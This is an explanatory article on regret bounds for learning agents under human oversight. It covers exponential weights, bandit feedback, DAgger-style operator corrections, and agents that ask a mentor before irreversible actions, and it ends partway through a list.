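# Regret bounds for learned agents under human oversight

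## What regret measures, and what the overseer must reveal

A learning agent's regret is the total reward that a reference policy would have collected over some period, minus the total the agent collected. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this difference. Most such theorems come from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that must act while still learning. The standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), traces the subject to the 1950s, when David Blackwell, James Hannan, Herbert Robbins and others studied long sequences of decisions under uncertainty. Computer scientists took up the subject as a model of learning in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

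Human oversight affects an agent through its reward. The overseer is the human, or human-run process, that corrects, labels, approves or interrupts the agent. The overseer's reactions are often the only evidence the agent has about which of its actions were good, so the overseer controls how much the agent can learn. Every regret bound depends on an assumption about what the overseer reveals after each decision, and the bound is several times larger if the overseer is assumed to reveal less.

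### The formula

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. "Reject every application that lacks a signature" is a policy, and so is a trained neural network. The comparator is the policy against which one measures the agent, and the comparator class, written Π, is the set of policies from which one picks the best as comparator. Suppose the agent makes T decisions. At decision t it observes a situation x_t and takes an action a_t, and r_t(a) is the reward that action a would earn there. Its regret is then

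$$R_T = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(x_t)) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Because the maximum is outside the sum, regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, a single policy used for all T decisions and chosen after seeing the whole record. This standard is demanding because nobody could have known at the start which policy would be best. It is also limited, because switching policies halfway through might have done better still. If the best policy in the class would have got 9,500 cases right and the agent got 9,350 right, the regret is 150. An agent that adapts well can beat every fixed policy, and its regret is then negative.

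Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision tends to zero. Many count losses instead of rewards. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct decision has a loss of 0, regret is the number of extra errors.

The formula measures external regret, because it scores the comparator on the situations and reactions that the agent's own behaviour produced. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret for worlds that react to the agent. Policy regret scores the comparator on the situations and reactions that the comparator would have produced.

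### New cases from the same source, or any cases at all

Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an undated essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes two kinds of performance guarantee by the data on which they hold. Under a batch guarantee, once the agent has trained on enough cases, its expected performance on a new case from the same distribution is close to that of the best fixed policy in the class. Under an online guarantee, the agent's total performance is close to that of the best fixed policy on any sequence of cases.

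Christiano prefers online guarantees because the cases a system meets after training usually differ from those it trained on. A payment filter trained on last year's frauds, for example, will face people who have since changed their methods. A batch guarantee then no longer applies, however many training cases there were, but an online guarantee still does, because its proof assumes no distribution. An online guarantee is also stronger because, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in his foreword to the current version of Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), one can run an online algorithm on independent draws from a fixed distribution and obtain an ordinary statistical guarantee from its regret bound.

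With a batch guarantee, the overseer can stop after labelling a training set, whereas an online guarantee requires the agent to keep receiving feedback and updating after each decision. If the labels stop after three months, the theorem covers only those three months. The guarantee also bounds only total regret, and Christiano objects that a predictor could satisfy it while failing on the few decisions that matter. He calls these models "pretty crude" even for algorithms designed to meet them, but argues that an informal idea of what it means to predict well is worse.

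### Learning from a hundred policies at once

An algorithm can do nearly as well as the best of many policies on an arbitrary sequence, without knowing in advance which is best. An easy case shows why. Suppose an agent must answer yes or no in each case and can consult 100 policies (the literature calls them experts), one of which is guaranteed never to err. The agent follows the majority of the policies that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of those policies were wrong too, and it discards them. A hundred policies can be halved at most six times before one is left, so the agent makes at most six mistakes, however long the sequence is.

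Real policies all make mistakes, and an agent that discarded each one at its first error would soon have none left. Exponential weighting replaces the discarding with a gradual loss of influence:

1. Give each of the N policies a weight of 1.
2. When a case arrives, find out what each policy would do with it. Draw one policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and take the action it recommends.
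3. Obtain the correct answer from the overseer. This shows which policies would have erred, including all those that the agent did not follow.
4. Multiply the weight of every policy that erred by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. Leave the other weights alone and go on to the next case.

The random draw in step 2 prevents an opponent from exploiting a predictable choice. Suppose an agent picks between two policies, "always yes" and "always no", by a predictable rule. An opponent who knows the rule can make the agent wrong on all 10,000 cases, while the better policy is wrong on at most 5,000. If the action is a number, such as a forecast temperature, and the loss is convex, the agent can use the weighted average of the policies' recommendations instead of a random draw. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse this version first.

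For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad \text{which becomes} \qquad R_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \ln N} \quad \text{when } \eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. If the best policy makes L* errors, its final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so W cannot end below that. At each step, W shrinks in proportion to the share of weight on policies that err, which equals the agent's probability of erring, p_t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the logarithm of W falls by at least $\eta p_t - \eta^2/8$ at step t. Summing over the steps and comparing W's starting and final values gives the bound, because frequent errors by the agent would push W below the best policy's final weight.

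With T = 10,000 decisions and N = 100 policies, ln N is about 4.6 and the best learning rate is about 0.061, so each error reduces a policy's weight by about 6%. The bound is the square root of 5,000 × 4.6, or about 152 extra errors. Half of these, 76, come from the term ln N/η, because the agent starts without knowing which policy is best. The other 76 come from ηT/8, because the agent also reacts to mistakes that were only bad luck. If the best policy errs on 5% of the cases, it makes 500 errors, and the agent makes at most 652 on average over its random draws, or about 6.5% of the cases.

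The allowance per decision shrinks slowly. It is about 15 percentage points over 100 decisions, which is too large to be of much use, and 0.15 percentage points over a million. The number of policies matters much less. Raising N from 100 to a million increases the bound for 10,000 decisions from 152 to only about 263, because the formula contains the logarithm of N.

The learning rate depends on T, the number of decisions the system will make, which operators seldom know in advance. They can instead restart the algorithm over periods of doubling length, but this multiplies the bound by about 3.4, to roughly 518. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a learning rate that declines over time, which gives a bound of about 304. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) reduces that to the square root of T ln N, about 215. Not knowing T therefore adds about 63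 errors to the bound in this example, which is tolerable.

Violating the other condition, that no single loss exceeds 1, can loosen the bound far more. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses of up to L, and with the best learning rate the bound grows in proportion to L. If the worst possible mistake does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, the limit rises from 152 to the harm of about 15,200 ordinary mistakes, over only 10,000 decisions.

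### When the overseer scores only the action taken

Step 3 above requires the overseer to reveal the correct answer to each case, or a score for every action the agent might have taken, so that the agent can work out how all 100 policies would have fared. Suppose instead that the agent chooses among ten standard replies to a customer and learns only whether the one it sent was satisfactory. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

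The agent can still run exponential weights by using estimated losses. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) presents an algorithm for this, Exp4, which divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action and assigns zero to every action not taken. Suppose the agent sends a certain reply one time in ten, and the reply fails, for a loss of 1. The estimated loss is then 10. The other nine times the estimate is zero, so on average it equals the true loss. The agent then assigns each policy the estimated loss of the action that policy recommended and updates the weights as before.

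The estimates are correct on average and very noisy, so the agent has to learn more cautiously. The learning rate falls from about 0.061 to about 0.0096, and the bound with K actions becomes

$$\sqrt{2\,T K \ln N},$$

which for T = 10,000, K = 10 and N = 100 is about 960. A comparator that errs on 5% of cases now allows the agent an error rate of up to 14.6%. To bring the allowance per decision back to the level of full feedback, the agent would need 4K times as many decisions, here 400,000 in place of 10,000. That factor of 40 is one way to put a price on the overseer's saying "wrong" without saying what would have been right.

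The figure of 960 also bounds only an expectation, and a lenient one, because it compares the agent's expected loss with that of the policy that is best in expectation. A single run can do worse. *Explore no more* (2015) gives a bound for a variant of Exp4 that holds with any chosen probability. In this example, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2,690 extra errors, more than a quarter of all decisions. An operator who will deploy the system only once has more reason to care about this bound than about the bound on the average.

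*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{TK \log(N/K)}$ on some sequences. An upper bound of the same order was already known, so a better algorithm could reduce worst-case regret by at most a constant factor. The proof sorts the policies into about K/2 groups, and the policies in each group recommend only two actions, which no other group uses. One policy in one group is right slightly more often than chance. Because acting on one group's advice reveals nothing about the others, the agent has to test the groups in turn, and it makes ordinary errors during each test.

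According to Christiano's essay on Arbital, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class if the agent can evaluate policies without using them, but typically in proportion to that number if it can't, because each policy then needs its own trial. The bandit bound lies between the two because policies can overlap. When a hundred policies share ten actions, one trial of an action is evidence about every policy that would have recommended it. This overlap helps much less when policies differ in long chains of actions whose effects build on each other, so in that setting Christiano's pessimistic case, regret proportional to the number of policies, is the realistic one.

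### Which comparator

These theorems don't require the policies to be good. If all 100 policies in the class err on 40% of cases, the full-feedback bound is still 152, and an agent that errs on 41.5% of cases satisfies it. A vendor could truthfully advertise that agent's average regret as under two percentage points. The guarantee only limits how much worse the agent does than the best policy in the class, so a regret figure can't show whether the agent is fit for use unless it comes with a description of the class and the error rate of its best member.

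The obvious remedy is a larger class, which adds little to the bound when feedback is full. Going from 100 policies to a million raises the bound by about 111 errors, so the guarantee improves if the best new policy makes at least 112 fewer errors than the best of the original 100. For classes too large to list, such as all the settings of an adjustable classifier, theorists replace ln N with a measure of the class's richness. A common measure for yes-or-no policies is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of this kind, but they assume that the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, which gives up the main attraction of the online guarantee.

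In discussions of overseen agents, four comparators come up again and again:

- *The best policy in a class.* This is the comparator of the theorems above, and the only one of the four that requires hindsight to identify.
- *The human overseer.* Low regret here means that handing the work to the agent did little harm. If the overseer's own judgments also serve as the correct answers, however, the overseer scores perfectly by definition, and regret is only a count of disagreements. The agent can never do better than the human on such a scale, even where it is right and the human is wrong.
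- *The existing rule*, such as a checklist or an older model. This is a class of one, and ln 1 = 0. An agent can reach zero regret by copying the rule, so the comparator is useful as a floor beneath an agent that tries to improve on it.
- *An ideal aligned model*, one that would do what its overseers want in every case. Nobody can run this policy. One can define regret against it but cannot calculate it, and any number that somebody reports comes from a stand-in.

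Christiano's own example of a benchmark is the best strategy that any living human could carry out. This is a human benchmark, like the overseer, but a more demanding one. A predictor that matches it is superhuman in his sense, since no actual person uses the best human strategy for every problem.

### What the overseer reveals

In his foreword to Orabona, Cesa-Bianchi uses a ten-label classifier and a spam filter to illustrate how feedback varies. Under full feedback, the learner can tell after each decision how every available action would have scored, as when the overseer names the correct label. Under bandit feedback, the learner receives a score only for the action it took, as when the overseer says only "right" or "wrong". Under selective feedback, the learner receives an outcome or label only for some cases, and its own decisions determine which ones. For example, users of a spam filter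 report mistakes in the mail that reached their inbox but never see the rest. Two other kinds of feedback are common where humans supervise machines. Under corrective feedback, the overseer replaces the agent's action with a preferred one but doesn't indicate how bad the original was. Under comparison feedback, the overseer says which of two outputs is better but doesn't score either.

The kind of feedback a reviewer gives can depend on the number of available actions. If exactly one of two answers is correct, marking one wrong reveals that the other is right, so a reviewer who marks every yes-or-no decision gives full feedback. With ten possible answers, the same work gives only bandit feedback, because marking one wrong doesn't reveal which of the others is right.

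All of this assumes that the overseer's answers are correct. If some are wrong, the algorithm's guarantee still holds for regret measured against the answers it received, but true regret may be higher. Each wrong answer can hide an error by the agent and also count an error against the comparator that it did not make, so with m wrong answers, true regret is at most the original bound plus 2m. An overseer who is wrong on 1% of 10,000 cases raises the bound from 152 to 352. The added 200 is more than the 152 due to the agent's uncertainty about which of the 100 policies to follow. At a fixed error rate, the extra term also grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so more data never brings the bound on average regret to zero.

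### Proved bounds and estimated shortfalls

People use the word "regret" for two quantities that are justified in different ways. The 152 is a proved bound, known before the agent makes its first decision. It holds for even the worst possible sequence of cases, provided that losses lie between 0 and 1, the class is fixed in advance, the agent receives the correct answer after every decision, and the agent runs the algorithm in the proof. A large neural network updated by gradient descent on whatever feedback arrives does not meet the last condition.

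An auditor can estimate the shortfall from data. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 10,000 decisions at random and establishes the truth about each. The agent erred on 28 and the comparator on 20, including 10 that both got wrong. The estimated shortfall is two percentage points, or 200 errors over the whole period. Its 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points, so the audit is compatible with anything from an agent slightly better than the comparator to one that made about 460 extra errors. The estimate requires no assumption about how the agent learns, but it does require a random sample, reliable answers, and a way to know what would have followed from the comparator's choice wherever it differed from the agent's. It describes the sampled period, so it supports a forecast only if the next period is similar.

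## A robot corrected by its operator

The simplest way to train a robot from a human operator is to record the operator doing the task and fit a policy that predicts the operator's action from the robot's sensor readings. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only the states the operator reached. A good driver keeps a car near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back from the edge. If a small error takes the cloned policy towards the edge, it must act on inputs unlike any in its training data and is likely to err again.

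### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so a whole run costs at most T. Let ε_t be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the operator at step t, in the states that the operator reaches, and let ε be the average of these over the run. Until its first wrong action the robot is on the operator's path, so the chance that it leaves the path at step t is at most ε_t. After that, nothing in the recordings constrains what it does, and the rest of the run may cost up to T. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* for the operator's policy. Then

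$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by two of them and note that some problems attain it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it equals 100, the maximum possible loss. A policy can lose that much with an average error rate of only 1% in the states the operator visits, if it chooses wrongly at the first step of every run and correctly in all the other states. Errors spread evenly over the run do less damage. A robot that has a 1% chance of erring at each step, and never recovers from its first error, loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

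### Labels for the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states where the learner needs it:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including those where it is in trouble. In early rounds the expert may control some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run stuck.
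3. Have the expert name the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new states and labels to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner has full feedback, because it can check any policy in the class against the expert's labels. The analysis treats each round as one decision in an online learning problem. The learner's choice in round i is a whole policy π_i, and its loss is the rate at which π_i disagrees with the expert on the states that π_i reached. Retraining on all the data amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best over the rounds so far, a rule called follow-the-leader. Unlike exponential weights, this rule involves no random draw. The proof that its regret is low requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning curved like a bowl. A regularised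 linear controller can meet this condition, but a deep network generally does not.

Let ε_N be the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight over the N rounds, and γ_N the learner's average regret. The learner's average loss is at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one of its N policies does as well as the average. DAgger therefore produces a policy that disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches itself, whereas behaviour cloning controls the error rate only on the states the expert reaches.

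To turn this rate into a cost, one needs to know how much harm a wrong action does. The recoverability constant, u, is the largest increase in expected total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. Imagine that the robot controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the robot and the expert disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Moving it all the way from the start of the run to the end adds at most u times the expected number of disagreements, so

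$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N).$$

If a mistake causes at most two steps' worth of trouble, u is 2. With T = 100, ε_N = 0.01 and negligible regret, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with 100 for cloning. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, as when a robot drops a glass, u may be 100 and the advantage over cloning disappears. The agent then has to ask before acting, because a correction would come too late.

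Recoverability also lets us get from external regret, γ_N, to a comparison with the expert on the expert's own path, as in policy regret.

The comparison of 2 with 100 somewhat favors DAgger, because its bound applies the 0.01 error rate to the learner's states, while the other bound applies it to the expert's. The learner's states are more varied and probably harder to fit. If the best policy in the class errs on 5% of them, DAgger's bound rises to 10. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that when the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the error that remains. The proof of DAgger's bound also needs many rounds, on the order of uT (here 200) if each round supplies unlimited runs, and u²T² (here 40,000) if each supplies only a few. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce the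 second figure.

Their own experiments still worked with only 20 rounds. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned from about 1,000 labelled images per round. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the extra laps were nearly all alike. An earlier interactive method, SMILe, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds, whereas DAgger's policy never fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300. In a third test, on handwritten words, DAgger raised character accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A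 wrong letter changes just one small part of the next input, so DAgger had less compounding error to prevent.

### An operator who takes over only when worried

Few operators will label every state a robot reaches. The labels are also less reliable than they look. For example, an expert who names steering angles without controlling the car doesn't feel their effects, and tends to respond late and then overcorrect. Operators find it more natural to watch and take the controls when something seems wrong. The learner then gets corrections for a few states and no feedback for the others, so it needs a rule for interpreting the lack of feedback.

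Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that the operator does nothing while the robot stays within a tolerated region of states and actions, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Their algorithm therefore labels the 15 steps before a takeover as bad and earlier steps without intervention as good enough, and it treats the operator's own actions as examples to copy. The robot chooses the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores of good-enough steps below a threshold and those of bad steps above it. Where the operator was in control, training also makes the operator's action score lower than the alternatives.

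The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's. If the scoring function is convex in its parameters, some policy in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches, and the comparator is the best fixed setting of the scoring function in hindsight. The loss here combines time outside the tolerated region with failures to copy the operator's recoveries. A robot with a low loss can still drive worse than the operator, who may tolerate a lot of mediocre driving.

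Spencer and colleagues also show why a learner shouldn't discard the steps where the operator didn't intervene. HG-DAgger, an earlier method, trains only on the steps that the operator controlled. In their counterexample, the robot can choose a turn that always leads to a takeover. A policy that always takes this turn and copies the operator's correction perfectly has zero loss under HG-DAgger, even though the operator has to intervene on every run.

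On a real car at one-tenth scale, the difference was smaller. HG-DAgger stopped colliding on a right-hand turn after 223 steps of human control, and the new method needed 311. Behaviour cloning was still colliding after 1,680. Learning from the operator's silence did make the driving on this turn smoother. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human.

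When an operator intervenes late, some bad steps are predictably labeled as good enough. If the operator takes over 25 steps after the robot leaves the tolerated region, the algorithm marks the last 15 steps as bad and the ten before them as good enough. Fifty such takeovers add 500 mislabeled steps to the data. If the operator stops watching, every step counts as approved and the measured regret is zero. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that an overly passive expert gave the robot too little feedback to learn from, while an overly strict one made it need many more samples. With an expert that judged similar-looking states inconsistently, the robot learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

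Real operators differ in when they step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert users waited until the robot met an obstacle. A fixed window of 15 steps will therefore mark some harmless steps as bad for one operator and miss some bad steps for another. *MILE* (2025) instead fits a model of when and how people intervene. In its study with a real robot, the model predicted takeovers better than two simpler estimators. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, uses a more cautious rule. The rule reduces the training weight of the five seconds before each takeover towards zero, so the robot doesn't learn to repeat the moves that led to the takeover.

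The operator's corrections are also unreliable. According to *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, earlier takeover methods typically assume that the human's action is optimal. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this assumption with eight people experienced in operating robots remotely, who supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, as the theory assumes. But the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference measure of each action's long-run value. A learner that copies every correction would therefore copy an action no better than the robot's own in at least three out of ten cases.

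### Whether recordings would have been enough

For over a decade, the contrast between T² and T was the standard theoretical argument for interactive correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the way theorists had analysed cloning. They train the cloned policy with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice and penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π, then with probability 1 − δ

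$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where n is the number of recorded runs and R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The length of the task matters only through R and the size of the class. If reward accrues at every step, R = T and the bound is linear in T, as DAgger's is. If all that counts is whether the task succeeds, R = 1 however many steps it takes. For 100 policies, R = 100 and 95% confidence, about 3,320 recorded runs guarantee a shortfall of at most 2.

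This is compatible with the T²ε bound, which starts from a per-step error rate. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the robot and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. A disagreement adds at most R to the regret. The chance of a disagreement falls in proportion to 1/n, without the factor of T that came from bounding errors step by step in the older argument.

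They also prove a limit on interactive methods. For any learning algorithm, with or without corrections, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which the shortfall is at least a constant times T/n. Mistakes in this problem are easy to recover from (u = 1), so the old argument fails even under that condition. Without further assumptions about the policy class, correction can't beat cloning by more than a constant factor when one counts whole runs.

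Correction still has an advantage in several situations, some of which Foster and colleagues identify. It can help when the policy uses separate parameters for each time step, though few practical systems do. It can also help when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but errors are easy to repair. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the second action can fix any error in the first. With correction, a learner picks up the repair after a few runs, while a cloning algorithm has to learn the whole pattern.

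The comparison also depends on how expert effort is measured. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead of whole runs. Their variant of DAgger gets one expert label per run and updates immediately. It has a better guarantee than cloning if providing a requested label takes much less effort than recording R/u steps, which is 50 steps when R = 100 and u = 2. In four simulated movement tasks, it often needed far fewer labels than cloning, with smaller gains on the easier tasks. However, the experts were neural networks, which labelled states without delay or fatigue.

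A human operator fits the assumptions behind the cloning result poorly. People see things that a robot's cameras miss, so the robot's class may contain no policy that acts as they do, and they don't always act the same way in the same state. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reply that Block co-authored, considers an expert who sometimes slips and acts at random, and a learner that should match what the expert would do without the slips. Once the slips exceed roughly one action in T, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows exponentially with T, whereas with corrections on the learner's own states it grows only polynomially. For a 100-step task the threshold is about 1% of actions, and the people in the *Q-OIL* study probably slipped much more often. The main results assume that the learner knows how the slips are distributed. The experiments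 concern arithmetic and language models, so they bear on robots only by analogy.

Continuous movement is a more direct problem for cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if small deviations can grow on their own, as when a robot balances a pole, the error of any method without interaction can be exponential in T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the milder results require a kind of match between learner and expert that is infeasible for continuous actions. However, Foster and colleagues found that regret stayed flat as runs got longer for a simulated walking robot with continuous controls. In that test, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, and the expert was deterministic. According to *The Pitfalls*, sufficiently varied recordings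 can also prevent the exponential growth, so correction is not the only remedy.

### What the robots of 2026 measure

Several recent systems apply takeovers to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes TIDE, in which the robot works, the operator intervenes when necessary, and the system retrains and redeploys the policy within the same session. TIDE labels each action as the human's or the policy's and uses the label in training. On four real manipulation tasks, performance without takeovers improved and the share of human intervention fell.

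*BEE* (2026) uses a separate model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension. The robot follows the predicted correction closely in the dimensions where people are consistent and has more freedom in the others. BEE scored 91.2% on average over three real tasks and one simulated task, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods with the same amount of online data. It also had the lowest intervention rate on every real task.

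The main results for both systems are task performance and intervention rates, not regret. The intervention rate is the weaker measure because it falls both when the robot improves and when the operator's attention lapses. TIDE's tests without takeovers avoid this ambiguity. BEE's margin is large, but it is measured against other learning algorithms. The robot's shortfall relative to the operator would be easy to estimate by having the operator perform the same tasks by remote control. If the operator completed 98 of 100 tasks and the robot 91, the estimated shortfall would be seven tasks per hundred.

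## An agent that can ask a mentor before an irreversible act

DAgger loses its advantage when one wrong action can ruin a whole run. Nearly every regret bound for learning by trial and error assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is reasonable when a few bad decisions can't do much harm. An agent that operates on patients or drives on public roads needs another way to learn, and the obvious one is to ask a mentor before it acts.

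### One fatal action

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action A. If it ever takes action B, it enters a trap, a state it can never leave, and earns nothing from then on. A second world is identical except that B earns the reward and A leads to the trap.

Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it starts with A with probability p, its first action falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so every algorithm has an expected regret of about 5,000 or more over 10,000 rounds in one of the two worlds. Running for longer doesn't reduce the average regret per round.

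Theorists usually avoid the problem of traps by assuming that the world has none or that the agent starts afresh after each attempt. They can also use external regret, which puts the comparator in the trap along with the agent. Neither can earn anything there, so the regret stops growing and the agent satisfies the bound despite having lost everything. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees of this sort explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.5% each round has less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds.

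### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent observes a situation x_t and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The payoff μ_t(x_t, a_t) is the probability that action a_t avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

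The comparator is the mentor's policy, π^m, which is fixed and need not be optimal. Plaut and colleagues define the regret as

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \; - \; \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t)\right].$$

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so if the regret on some sequence is 0.05, the agent's chance of survival is e^{-0.05} times the mentor's, or about 95% of it.

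One payoff of zero lowers a sum of payoffs by a single point, but it makes a product of payoffs zero. Small risks also accumulate. For example, the full-feedback bound of 152 errors in 10,000 decisions allows an average shortfall of about 1.5 percentage points. If that were a 1.5% risk of catastrophe in each round, the chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds would be less than one in 10^65.

Sublinear regret is therefore not enough, and Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero as T, the planned length of the whole run, grows. This is possible because an agent with a longer run ahead of it can be more cautious from the start, even though a later round can hardly undo a risk already taken. Plaut and colleagues also require the number of queries to be sublinear, so that the share of rounds in which the agent needs the mentor tends to zero.

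The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice one finds out whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x', the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

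### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, an algorithm must in general either query the mentor in some fixed share of all rounds or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows in advance which situations it will face.

In the proof, Plaut and colleagues represent each situation as a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and divide the line into equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so local generalization holds. Asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others.

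Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, which gives the agent about one chance in 77,000 of surviving all the rounds, while the mentor is certain to survive.

With a million sections, a mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have a fair chance of surviving. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

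### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a restricted class. If that class is learnable in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, then some algorithm's regret and query rate both tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions under which this holds.

The first is a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner, when the opponent chooses each case after seeing the learner's earlier answers and some rule in the class must fit every answer declared correct. It is infinite for rules of the form "approve if the score is above c" on a continuous scale. The opponent can present a score from the middle of the range where c might still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. This halves the range but always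 leaves some value of c that fits all the declared answers, so the opponent can repeat it forever.

The second condition is a finite VC dimension together with a smooth adversary. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can approve the lower of two scores and reject the higher. A smooth adversary chooses a probability distribution for the next case instead of the exact case, and the probability of any region can be at most 1/σ times the region's share of the space. With σ = 0.01, a region that makes up a thousandth of the space has a probability of at most 10%. As the range in which the learner is unsure shrinks, the adversary therefore can't keep producing cases in it.

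Neither condition covers the construction with the sections. As the number of sections grows, the construction's possible mentors can label larger and larger sets of cases in every possible way, so their VC dimension has no limit.

### How the agent decides when to ask

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee from survival to reward. Their version of the algorithm can use any good online learner as its default. With exponential weights, the agent keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the mentor's class, a weight for each policy, and a memory of the unfamiliar cases about which it has asked. Each round has four steps:

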